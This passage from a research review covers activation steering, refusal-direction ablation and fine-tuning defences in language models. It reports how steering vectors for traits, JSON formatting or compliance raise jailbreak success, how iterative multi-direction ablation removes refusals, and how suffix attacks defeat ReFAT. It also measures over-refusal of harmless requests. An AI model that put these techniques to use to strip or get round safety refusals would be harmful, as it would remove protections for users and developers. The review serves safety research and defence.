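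The largest deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%, but that covers all the steering experiments, including those on bias and hallucination. The social tests are also less precise than the others. Each has about 110 prompts, and earlier work found that the judge model's agreement with human annotators on them averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 for the refusal judge. Siu and colleagues advise treating the social results as trends.

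They offer only a general hypothesis for why suppressing refusal would affect social behaviour, which is that models represent many features with overlapping directions. A simpler possibility is that a chat model avoids some of these behaviours by declining. When a user asks it to be a friend, it may respond that it is only an AI, which is similar to the refusals that Joad and colleagues produced with their body-related direction. A model that can no longer decline might agree to the request.

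Siu and colleagues didn't test adding refusal, for two reasons. Earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, which would leave nothing useful to measure in the other areas. Attack success was also below 5% before steering, so steering could hardly lower it. Both reasons apply to strong steering on plain harmful requests. But Joad and colleagues' results on Gemma show that weak steering doesn't always cause blanket refusal, and attack templates would have raised the attack success rate before steering. The benchmark leaves out the side effects of adding a moderate amount of refusal, which a developer would most want to know.

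The researchers also tried dropping the filter and steering only when a detector like the one in CAST fired. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. Some side effects remained for other targets. For example, steering Llama to stay faithful to a supplied text made it more likely to answer harmful requests, even with the detector.

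### Vectors for other traits

Li and colleagues studied this kind of accident systematically. They tested nine trait vectors, six models and 100 harmful requests, with and without simple attack templates, using multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Their judge had a separate category for incomprehensible replies, so broken text didn't count as a successful attack.

Steering lowered the attack success rate by as much as 50 percentage points and raised it by as much as 57, depending on the trait, model and template. On requests without a template, the change was usually under 15 points, but there were exceptions. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a template raised the steered rate to 80%.

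A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it.

The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Under one of the templates, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success per unit of the multiplier was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, at 0.15. In the other five, vectors that pointed towards refusal made the model safer and those that pointed away made it less safe. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern held across three model families.

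The same pattern appeared with harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced false refusals, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, increased them sharply. Some of the extra safety from trait vectors therefore comes from models refusing more often in general, even when requests are harmless.

### Removing the overlap

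If overlap with the refusal direction causes the change in safety, removing the overlap should prevent that change. Li and colleagues tested this by ablating the refusal direction from each trait vector before adding the vector to the model. The model's own activations keep their refusal component, so this tests only what the vector contributes. The average change in attack success shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B, under the template with the strongest correlations, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Overlap therefore has a causal effect, but about four fifths of the change remained after it was removed.

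A trait vector's overlap with the measured refusal direction can predict its effect on refusal well while accounting for little of that effect. Suppose that refusal depends on the sum of two numbers, and the measured direction captures only the first. If every trait vector shifts the second number four times as much as the first, its overlap with the measured direction predicts its effect perfectly. A vector that shifts the two by −1 and −4 lowers the sum by 5. Removing the overlap cancels the −1, which repairs 20% of the drop, but the sum still falls by 4.

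This is close to one of Li and colleagues' explanations, that refusal involves several directions and they removed only one. Their other explanation is that later layers recreate the refusal component from what is left of the vector. The first explanation, unlike the second, implies that a better choice of direction should fix the problem.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for such a direction by optimisation. They confusingly call their method CAST as well, though it has nothing to do with the conditional steering of that name. It learns a direction to ablate from the trait vector by solving:

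minimise the loss of refusals on harmful requests, subject to (1) little change in the trait's effect and (2) no increase in refusals of harmless requests

The loss of refusals is measured as the sum of p log(p/q) over typical refusal words, where p is a word's probability in the unsteered model and q is its probability in the steered one. If p is 0.8 and steering lowers the probability to 0.4, the word contributes 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the word contributes −0.09. Since negative values are better, the optimisation rewards making the model refuse more than it did without steering, as long as the steering meets the two constraints.

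Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were tested on plain requests, three simple templates and three automated attacks, which the optimisation had not used. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Average attack success (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original trait vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
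| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors reduced attack success slightly on Qwen 7B and Llama and more on Qwen 14B. Removing the learned direction brought attack success below the unsteered rate on both Qwen models and close to it on Llama. The average was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered rate for any combination of model, multiplier and attack. The edited vectors kept 88% of their original effect on the trait in Qwen 14B, and their effect was slightly stronger than before in the other two models. On a test of borderline but harmless requests, false refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered rate.

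Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector contains a separable component that harms safety and contributes little to the trait. Their results show that a safer vector with the same effect exists, which is what a developer needs. The results are weaker evidence about what was in the original vector, because ablating a freely chosen direction can add components as well as remove them. For example, suppose refusal lies along the first axis and the trait vector is (0,2), which has no refusal component. Ablating the direction (−1,1) turns the trait vector into (1,1), which pushes towards refusal. The edited vector could therefore compensate for a safety problem without removing its cause. Attack success also fell below the unsteered rate, which suggests that the method does more than remove a harmful component.

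Both constraints were essential. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised false refusals by 13 points over the unsteered model. Dropping both constraints raised them by 50 points and reversed the effect on corrigibility, because the model refused most questions. The paper describes the harmful component as "tightly entangled" with the parts that carry the trait and appropriate refusals. Removing more directions didn't help much. In a test on Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by 8.7 points rather than 6.8 but more than halved the effect on the trait. Removing four or eight was no safer than removing one.

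### Vectors for compliance and formatting

Developers are more likely to deploy a vector that makes a model more useful than one for power-seeking. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors of the first kind on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and the other to make the model reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

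They computed the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They computed the JSON vector by comparing requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They then moved each activation along the JSON vector to the average level for requests with the instruction, which is the same operation as an affine edit.

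Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of its replies in valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But both vectors made all three models answer more harmful requests. With the compliance vector, Llama 3 answered 38.5% of 400 plain harmful requests, up from 2%. With the JSON vector, Llama 2 answered 11.5%, up from none.

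Steering also made automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request more successful. One succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama 2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. The success rates of two others rose by 10 and 14 percentage points with the compliance vector and by 4 and 6 points with the JSON vector. Those two tests used only 50 requests each, so the JSON gains amount to two and three requests.

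The compliance result is less surprising because Xiong and colleagues made that vector by reversing the sign of a refusal vector. Using harmless training requests doesn't change what the vector does. The JSON vector is a better test of whether unrelated steering weakens refusal, since its construction doesn't involve refusal.

Their explanation is that steering changes the first few words of the reply. Safety-trained models typically either refuse or begin to answer at the start, then continue in line with what they have already written. If a vector makes an opening such as "I can't" less likely, the model may begin to answer and keep going. A JSON reply, for example, has to open with a bracket, so it can't open with the usual apology.

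To test this, they took 125 harmful replies written by another model and measured how much steering changed the predicted probability of each next token. The change was largest at the first few tokens and then levelled off. This fits the explanation, but almost any method of suppressing refusal would give the same pattern, because after the first few tokens the steered and unsteered models are both continuing a reply that has already begun to comply, so their predictions differ less. A stronger test would apply the vector only during the opening, or only after it, and compare how often the model refuses.

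Xiong and colleagues also report that steering moves the model's activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from a late layer, 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under the compliance vector and 58% under the JSON vector. These percentages are hard to interpret because the plotting method, t-SNE, preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances. They are also about the same for both vectors, although the compliance vector generally did more damage to safety.

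As a possible remedy, the researchers computed the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. In a preliminary test, the new vector weakened refusal less than the original and kept most of the benefit on harmless requests.

### Vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model that was never fine-tuned. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming requests. They averaged the difference in activations at each layer to get a vector for that layer, then added the vectors at selected layers of the original model.

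The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that got a reply both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Original with vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Two smaller Qwen models gave similar results. On Qwen3.5 27B, the harmful replies covered all 16 categories in two test sets, including fraud and disinformation. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also worked. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the bad examples matter, not just the extra training.

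The vector did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from in all six models. The researchers multiplied the difference by 3, which pushed the activations at those layers well beyond where fine-tuning had moved them. This is a likelier explanation for the extra harm than the paper's, which is that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning. The steered replies contained less stray computer code than those of the fine-tuned models.

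These results may not be emergent misalignment in the original sense. According to the paper's review of earlier work, emergently misaligned models may still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. The tests here use direct harmful requests, which the original models almost always refused, so a vector that only suppressed refusal would score highly. Open-ended questions that no model would refuse would show whether the vector changes the model's values or only its willingness to answer.

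### Steering for truthfulness

Steering can also cause the opposite problem, making a model less informative because it avoids committing to an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the refusal trap in *IDEEA*. They steered six models for truthfulness and scored the models' TruthfulQA answers for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truth without giving any useful answers.

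Their main example is inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads and so changes the residual stream only indirectly. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of true answers from 93.7% to 95.7% and the share of uninformative ones from 37% to 45%. Refusals fell to 31%, from 36.5% for the unsteered model in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that refusals rose. Uninformative answers of other kinds increased from under 1% to about 14%. On Llama 3 8B, uninformative answers rose from 21% to 28% while refusals almost disappeared. On both Gemma 2 models, the method made answers more informative.

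Other parts of the same results provide better evidence for the refusal trap. The researchers also steered three of the models with a truth-related feature from a sparse autoencoder. With this steering, 34% of Gemma 2 9B's answers were refusals, whereas only 27% had been uninformative for any reason without it. On Gemma 2 2B, refusals reached 71%, compared with 61% uninformative answers before steering. Truthfulness steering can therefore increase refusals, although CAA vectors for truthfulness cut them from 36.5% to 15% on Llama 2.

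Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers form several clusters in activation space, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction may push every question towards the same cluster. Their method groups the activations into clusters and picks a direction for each input. On Llama 2 it reduced refusals to between 8% and 14%, depending on the version. The clusters may not be the reason, since CAA also reduced refusals on that model with one fixed direction.

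### Effects that overlap doesn't explain

Overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction explains why steering for an unrelated trait can make a model more or less safe, and why false refusals change too. It also implies that reversing a vector should reverse its effect on refusal, but this sometimes doesn't happen.

In Li and Kasneci's experiments on Llama, the original trait vectors weakened safety both when added and when subtracted. Under one template, average attack success rose by 37 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 13 points at −1.5. The rise in both directions may be partly an artefact of averaging. The unsteered rate was only about 1.5%, so a vector that strengthens refusal can hardly lower it. Suppose one trait vector raises attack success by 50 points when added and lowers it by 1 when subtracted, while another lowers it by 1 when added and raises it by 50 when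 subtracted. Each vector behaves as overlap predicts, yet the average rises by 24.5 points in both directions.

The results for the edited vectors on Qwen 7B are harder to dismiss. Under the same template, these vectors lowered attack success by 12.5 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 25 points at −1.5. The unsteered model answered many of the harmful requests in these tests, so attack success could have risen or fallen. Shifting activations by a fixed amount along a single refusal direction can't strengthen refusal with both signs. Refusal must respond to these vectors in a less regular way, perhaps because later layers react differently to each sign.

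According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that random vectors can also weaken refusal. This is difficult to explain, because a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular refusal direction and should point slightly towards it as often as away. One possible explanation is that adding any large vector moves activations away from the region where safety training taught the model to recognise harm. But the vectors from secure-code fine-tuning were harmless, which counts against this explanation unless they were also much shorter.

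Similarity to the refusal direction can therefore warn developers that a steering vector is risky, but low similarity doesn't guarantee that it is safe. On Llama, the worst combination of trait and attack had a success rate of 51.2% with the original vectors and 51.4% after Li and Kasneci removed the refusal direction from them. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model itself on harmful requests and attacks before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

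## Training experiments and what they imply for safety fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues took their ablation results as evidence that current safety fine-tuning is brittle. Ablating one direction makes a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse, takes little computing power, and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. They argue that the fine-tuning must therefore have given the model only a superficial tendency to refuse, leaving it otherwise willing to help with anything, and that developers shouldn't rely on the fine-tuning for protection.

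The finding is solid for open models and doesn't depend on the random seed used in training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for twelve models, built from three base models with four random seeds each for the later training. In all twelve, ablating the model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests. The rest of the argument is less secure, because it depends on what an attacker could already do without ablation and assumes that the training changed only the direction that controls refusal.

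### What ablation adds to an attacker's options

Ablation requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ablate a direction, but they can also fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training examples are unrelated to refusal, as it did in the Qwen models trained on insecure code. Ablating an open model takes fewer resources than fine-tuning it, but doesn't make anything new possible. Even a model that resisted every ablation could still be fine-tuned to refuse less.

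Companies that keep their weights private can't ignore the problem entirely, because attackers may still get the weights through theft or an insider (Labunets, 2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*).

The brittleness argument would apply much more broadly if ordinary text attacks worked by suppressing the same direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested this on chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, rewrites by another language model, a genetic algorithm and templates written by people. On requests where the attacks succeeded, all four kinds shifted the average activation away from refusal, far more consistently than chance would predict. Arditi and colleagues had earlier seen this shift with one suffix on one model.

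Yu and colleagues then ran the successful attacks again, but reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average for unmodified harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working. However, pushing activations to that level can also make models refuse harmless requests, so the reset might stop an attack that works in a different way. Applying the same reset to harmless requests would show how much of the drop in successful attacks comes from undoing the attack and how much from forcing a refusal.

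### Refusal before safety training

Testing whether fine-tuning added only a thin layer requires a comparison with the base model, which has only learned to predict text. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the public Tülu 3 collection of example conversations, and Meta's own chat model. They computed a refusal direction in each version and tried it on the others. The table gives the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase, out of 100 requests of each kind.

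| Model | Direction from | Harmful requests refused, direction ablated (%) | Harmless requests refused, direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21 | 1 |
| Base | Base | 17 | 59 |
| Tülu fine-tuned | No steering | 99 | 1 |
| Tülu fine-tuned | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Tülu fine-tuned | Tülu fine-tuned | 79 | 100 |
| Meta chat | No steering | 98 | 0 |
| Meta chat | Base | 95 | 8 |
| Meta chat | Tülu fine-tuned | 36 | 98 |
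| Meta chat | Meta chat | 1 | 100 |

The base model already refused about a fifth of the harmful requests. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that also found refusals in base models and showed that a chat model's refusal direction can steer the base model it came from. Safety training therefore builds on refusal behavior that the base model already has, perhaps because recent training text includes conversations with chatbots.

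Training also changes the refusal direction. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions in the two trained versions, and ablating it from those versions had almost no effect. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same. Du and colleagues conclude that a base model's refusal direction transfers poorly to its trained versions. However, adding the base direction made the Tülu model refuse 85% of harmless requests. As with several of Joad and colleagues' directions, a vector can be good at triggering refusal even if the model's own refusals don't depend on it.

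The most interesting result for the brittleness argument is that ablating the Tülu model's own direction left most of its refusals in place (79%). A badly estimated direction can't fully explain this, because ablating the same direction cut the Meta chat model's refusals from 98% to 36%. Refusal seems to be harder to remove from the Tülu model.

Labunets found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. On 60 harmful requests, ablation removed far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, than after the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning. Yet the refusal directions at all these stages were closely aligned. If the pattern holds more widely, imitation alone produces refusals that are fairly hard to ablate, and something in the later stages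 makes them easier to remove. That would be a problem with particular training recipes rather than with safety fine-tuning in general. But the evidence is thin, because the stages differ in data as well as method, and phrase matching would count a Tülu reply as a refusal if it opened with an apology and then complied.

### Three ways of training refusal

A cleaner test is to train the same base models in different ways, as Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They compared supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on replies that reason about safety before deciding, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The table gives, in per cent, the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and then the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless requests that look risky.

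| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO was clearly the best of the three methods at resisting these attacks, but some of its advantage may come from its training data. The data differed somewhat between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, whereas ORPO, which needed pairs of replies, used 11,179 prompts matched to that safety dataset.

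The experiments used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes, to find which parts of each model produce refusals. The results depended on the training method and the model. In Llama, a single attention head that suppresses refusal had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning. After training with reasoning, a feed-forward block near the output had the largest effect, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several such blocks. In Gemma, many components had similar effects after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, while a few components had uneven effects after training with reasoning. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects after all three training methods. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled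 the direction from training with reasoning.

So training changes much more than one direction, and two models that refuse equally often may do so through different components. Even if one direction controls refusal, it doesn't follow that training changed only one direction. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test ablation, so their results don't show that any of these models would resist it.

They tested how well adding a refusal vector works after each kind of training, adding it either at the layers where the refusal direction is largest or at the layers where patching had the largest effect. The table gives the percentage-point drop in attack success on a sample of 250 disguised requests.

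| Model and training | Layers with the largest direction | Layers with the largest patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma, supervised with reasoning | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, supervised | 28.2 | 10.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a model recognises harm in one set of layers and carries out the refusal in another, and that steering works better on the recognition layers. A simpler explanation is that steering at later layers leaves fewer layers to act on the vector. In both Gemma models, the layers with the largest patching effects came after those with the largest direction. Steering a single attention head worked badly in every model where they tried it, and it made Llama loop on one token or repeat the question.

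Whether steering damaged other abilities depended mainly on the base model. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, steering hardly changed Gemma's accuracy. It reduced Llama's from 35.5% to zero in the version trained with supervised fine-tuning, and from 28.5% to zero in the version trained with ORPO. Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so both Llama models showed little knowledge of the material even before steering. The zero scores mean that the steered models stopped giving usable answers, which suggests that steering made their text incoherent rather than removing knowledge.

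The paper's main conclusion is that there is an "alignment trilemma", because no training method gave refusals that were all three of spread over many components, separable from general ability and correctable through small edits. This is a fair summary of the nine trained models, but "trilemma" suggests that the three properties conflict, which the experiments don't establish. Gemma trained with reasoning comes close to having all three. It had almost no over-refusal, its accuracy was stable under steering, and steering made it safer. Nguyen and colleagues object that reasoning makes replies take more compute, but that isn't one of their three criteria. They also didn't try steering single heads in that model. A better reason to reject it is that the model still answered 39% of the disguised harmful requests.

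### Varied refusal openings

Labunets asks why refusal ends up concentrated in so few directions, and traces it to the way refusals begin. Most safety datasets contain thousands of replies that open with the same few words. When a model learns to produce the opening token r, the gradient at the last layer is

g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the vector for token r and Wp is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction, towards w_r. If every refusal opens with "I", every training example pushes towards the same vector, whatever the request was about.

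Stable rank measures how concentrated such a set of vectors is. It divides the total squared length of the vectors by the amount that lies along their single most important direction. Suppose that a model's activations on four harmful requests differ from the harmless average as follows:

| Four differences | Squared length along first axis | Along second axis | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) four times | 36 | 0 | 36/36 = 1 |
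| (3,0) three times, (0,3) once | 27 | 9 | 36/27 = 1.33 |
| (3,0) twice, (0,3) twice | 18 | 18 | 36/18 = 2 |

Ablating the first axis removes every difference in the top row but only half of those in the bottom row. The stable rank of the opening tokens is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 16 if there are sixteen equally common openings, and 2 if half of all refusals open with "I", however varied the other half is.

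In OLMo 2 1B, the differences between activations on harmful requests and the average activation on harmless ones had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, measured on sets of 60 requests. A single small training step on a refusal's first token produced activation changes that were similarly concentrated in a few directions. In the middle of the network, the main axis of those changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Learning a refusal's first token therefore accounts for part, but not all, of the refusal direction.

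Two experiments test whether ablation is less effective when refusals are more varied. In one, Labunets left the model unchanged and selected nine sets of 80 harmful requests. The dataset's refusals used from 1 to 16 different openings per set. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation caused a smaller rise in harmful replies and a slightly smaller drop in refusals. But the model's own refusals were much less varied than the dataset's. The sets also contained different requests, so topic or difficulty could explain the association.

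In the other experiment, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. At checkpoints where the copies refused about 60% of the questions, those trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation affected them less. Across all of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

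That difference is encouraging but small. If the rates cover the 40 training questions, the difference is seven questions, with one training run behind each rate, so chance could account for it. The attack also used only a single direction, and Labunets left attacks with several directions out of scope. If variety only spreads refusal across two or three directions, an attacker can ablate them all. Labunets writes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

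In the same experiment, with both 8 and 16 openings, ablation was most effective around the point where the model first reached its highest refusal rate, and became less effective as training continued. Training for longer might therefore protect a model as much as varying the openings does. But the dataset was so small that this decline in effectiveness could also mean the model was memorising the questions.

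*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a related method that trains models on extended refusals to spread the refusal signal over more of the reply. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

### Training models to resist manipulation

Other researchers have tried to train resistance into models directly. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) groups these methods by what they train. Circuit breakers retrain a model to redirect the internal states that lead to harmful output. Representation bending (RepBend) changes the geometry of a model's refusal representations during fine-tuning. Adversarial training attacks the model as it learns and rewards it for still refusing.

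Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, is adversarial training with ablation as the attack. Every four training steps, it recomputes a refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. For some of the harmful requests, it removes that direction while the model runs and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to recognise harm without its most obvious signal. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully, with nothing removed. The table compares attack success rates for ReFAT and other methods on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three judge models.

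| Training (attack success in %) | Refusal direction removed | Optimised suffixes | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 53.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| More ordinary refusal training | 50.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| Optimised attack prompts (R2D2) | 43.9 | 22.5 | 19.4 |
| Perturbed input embeddings (CAT) | 36.5 | 11.8 | 16.1 |
| Perturbed residual stream (LAT) | 45.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 |
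| ReFAT | 10.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 |

With ReFAT, removing the direction hardly increased the share of requests the model answered, which was already 7.6% without any attack. The same attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma. General ability changed little. ReFAT used about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning, while the two perturbation methods used about ten times as many.

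Additional ordinary refusal training made almost no difference to Llama, which supports the brittleness argument for that kind of training. ReFAT's results count against the stronger claim that fine-tuning can't do better. The comparison in the first column favours ReFAT because it was trained against that attack. Against suffixes, two other methods did better than ReFAT on Llama. Yu and colleagues also show suffixes that still defeated ReFAT, often by getting the model to switch to Italian or heavy slang, which the English instructions used to find the refusal direction didn't cover.

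In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) tested ReFAT and their own method against a stronger attack on Llama 3.2 1B. The attack ablates one direction, recomputes the difference in means on the ablated model, ablates the new direction too, and repeats this up to twenty times. They counted how many directions had to be ablated before refusals of harmful requests fell clearly below 30%.

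Their own method, mean matching, is meant to stop an attacker from computing a vector to ablate. During fine-tuning, it penalises any difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests at every layer. If the averages were identical, the attacker's vector, which is the difference between them, would be zero. The model could satisfy the penalty by treating all requests alike, so they added distillation, which trains it to match the original model's next-token probabilities.

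| Training | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 98.2 | 7.8 | 4 |
| Distillation alone | 97.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mean matching with distillation | 95.2 | 3.6 | 11 |
| ReFAT, one pass over the data | 100.0 | 23.8 | 9 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100.0 | 21.2 | 12 |

The model with mean matching refused fewer harmless requests than the original model, but its advantage in resisting the attack depended on which layers the attack searched for directions. When the search covered only the first 80% of the layers, the model with mean matching was nearly three times as resistant as the original. When Merchan and colleagues extended the search to all layers, the attack succeeded against the model with mean matching after 3 directions but failed against the original model even after all 20.

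In the second of those results, the attacker had more options but did worse. This can happen because the search picks the best-looking direction at each step, and a good first choice can lead to a poor sequence. A successful attack therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search went wrong. The best known attack on the original model needs 4 directions and the best on the "protected" version needs 3, so there is no evidence of any protection. The training had moved the signal into the layers that the first search skipped. A simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests with about 99% accuracy using the trained model's activations.

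The method also failed to transfer. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, mean matching lowered the number of directions from 2 to 1.

ReFAT's over-refusal rate of 21% to 24% in Merchan and colleagues' tests is much worse than in Yu and colleagues' own tests, where Llama 3 8B still answered 97.6% of the harmless but risky-looking requests in XSTest. Yu and colleagues had included 150 XSTest requests in the training data, so the model had already been trained on similar examples. Merchan and colleagues also used a much smaller model and updated all of its weights instead of training a small add-on. When they combined ReFAT's form of training with distillation, the model met their refusal targets but lost 3.7 points on MMLU.

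Results for defences are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks. *INSEP* tabulates the attacks used in each earlier defence's own paper. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that several fine-tuning defences gave little protection when attackers could search over many variants of a permanent weight edit. A defence's score against an attacker who adapts to it is much stronger evidence of robustness than its score against a fixed attack.

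### Vectors from a model's own training data

If fine-tuning shapes the refusal direction, the examples used in fine-tuning might give the best steering vector. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Tülu 3 8B, whose training data are public. For each of seven safety datasets, three of which were used to train the model, they computed a steering vector as the difference in means between 128 refused and 128 answered prompts. As a control, they repeated everything on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which as far as anyone knows was not trained on any of these datasets.

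They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the activations on the training data form an elliptical cloud, and a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes separates refused from answered prompts. The difference in means between the two groups then lies along that axis, which is the shortest route across the boundary. The proof would hold for any dataset with those properties, so it gives no special reason to use the model's own training data.

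For each vector, the researchers tried every whole-number multiplier up to 12 for removing refusal and up to 8 for adding it. A prompt counted as steerable if any multiplier produced the intended behaviour in readable text. The score averages the share of harmful prompts that the vector could make the model answer and the share of harmless prompts that it could make the model refuse.

| Dataset | In Tülu's training data | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B chat |
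|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, unused examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, vectors from the three datasets it trained on averaged about 0.07 higher than vectors from the others. The gap was larger, at 0.09, on the Llama model, which hadn't trained on those datasets, so the advantage can't come from the model having seen the data. CoCoNot supports this, since the examples Tülu trained on steered it no better than those it didn't. Without Do-Not-Answer, the gap shrinks to about 0.01 on Tülu and 0.04 on Llama. The study is better evidence that some safety datasets make better vectors than others on both models.

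Bodin and colleagues' scores are also higher than any developer could expect in use, because the researchers let the multiplier differ from prompt to prompt. If steering works on one prompt only at a multiplier of 3 and on another only at 9, both count toward the score, though no single multiplier would work for both.

For models with secret training data, the researchers tried membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in the training data from evidence such as the probability the model assigns to it. They built vectors from the 128 refusals and 128 answers judged most likely to have been in the training data. On Tülu, these vectors scored 0.974 to 0.979, within the range of ten random selections (0.949 to 0.981). On Llama, they scored 0.489 to 0.885, well below the random average of 0.943. Choosing examples at random is simpler and at least as safe.

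### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning as safeguards

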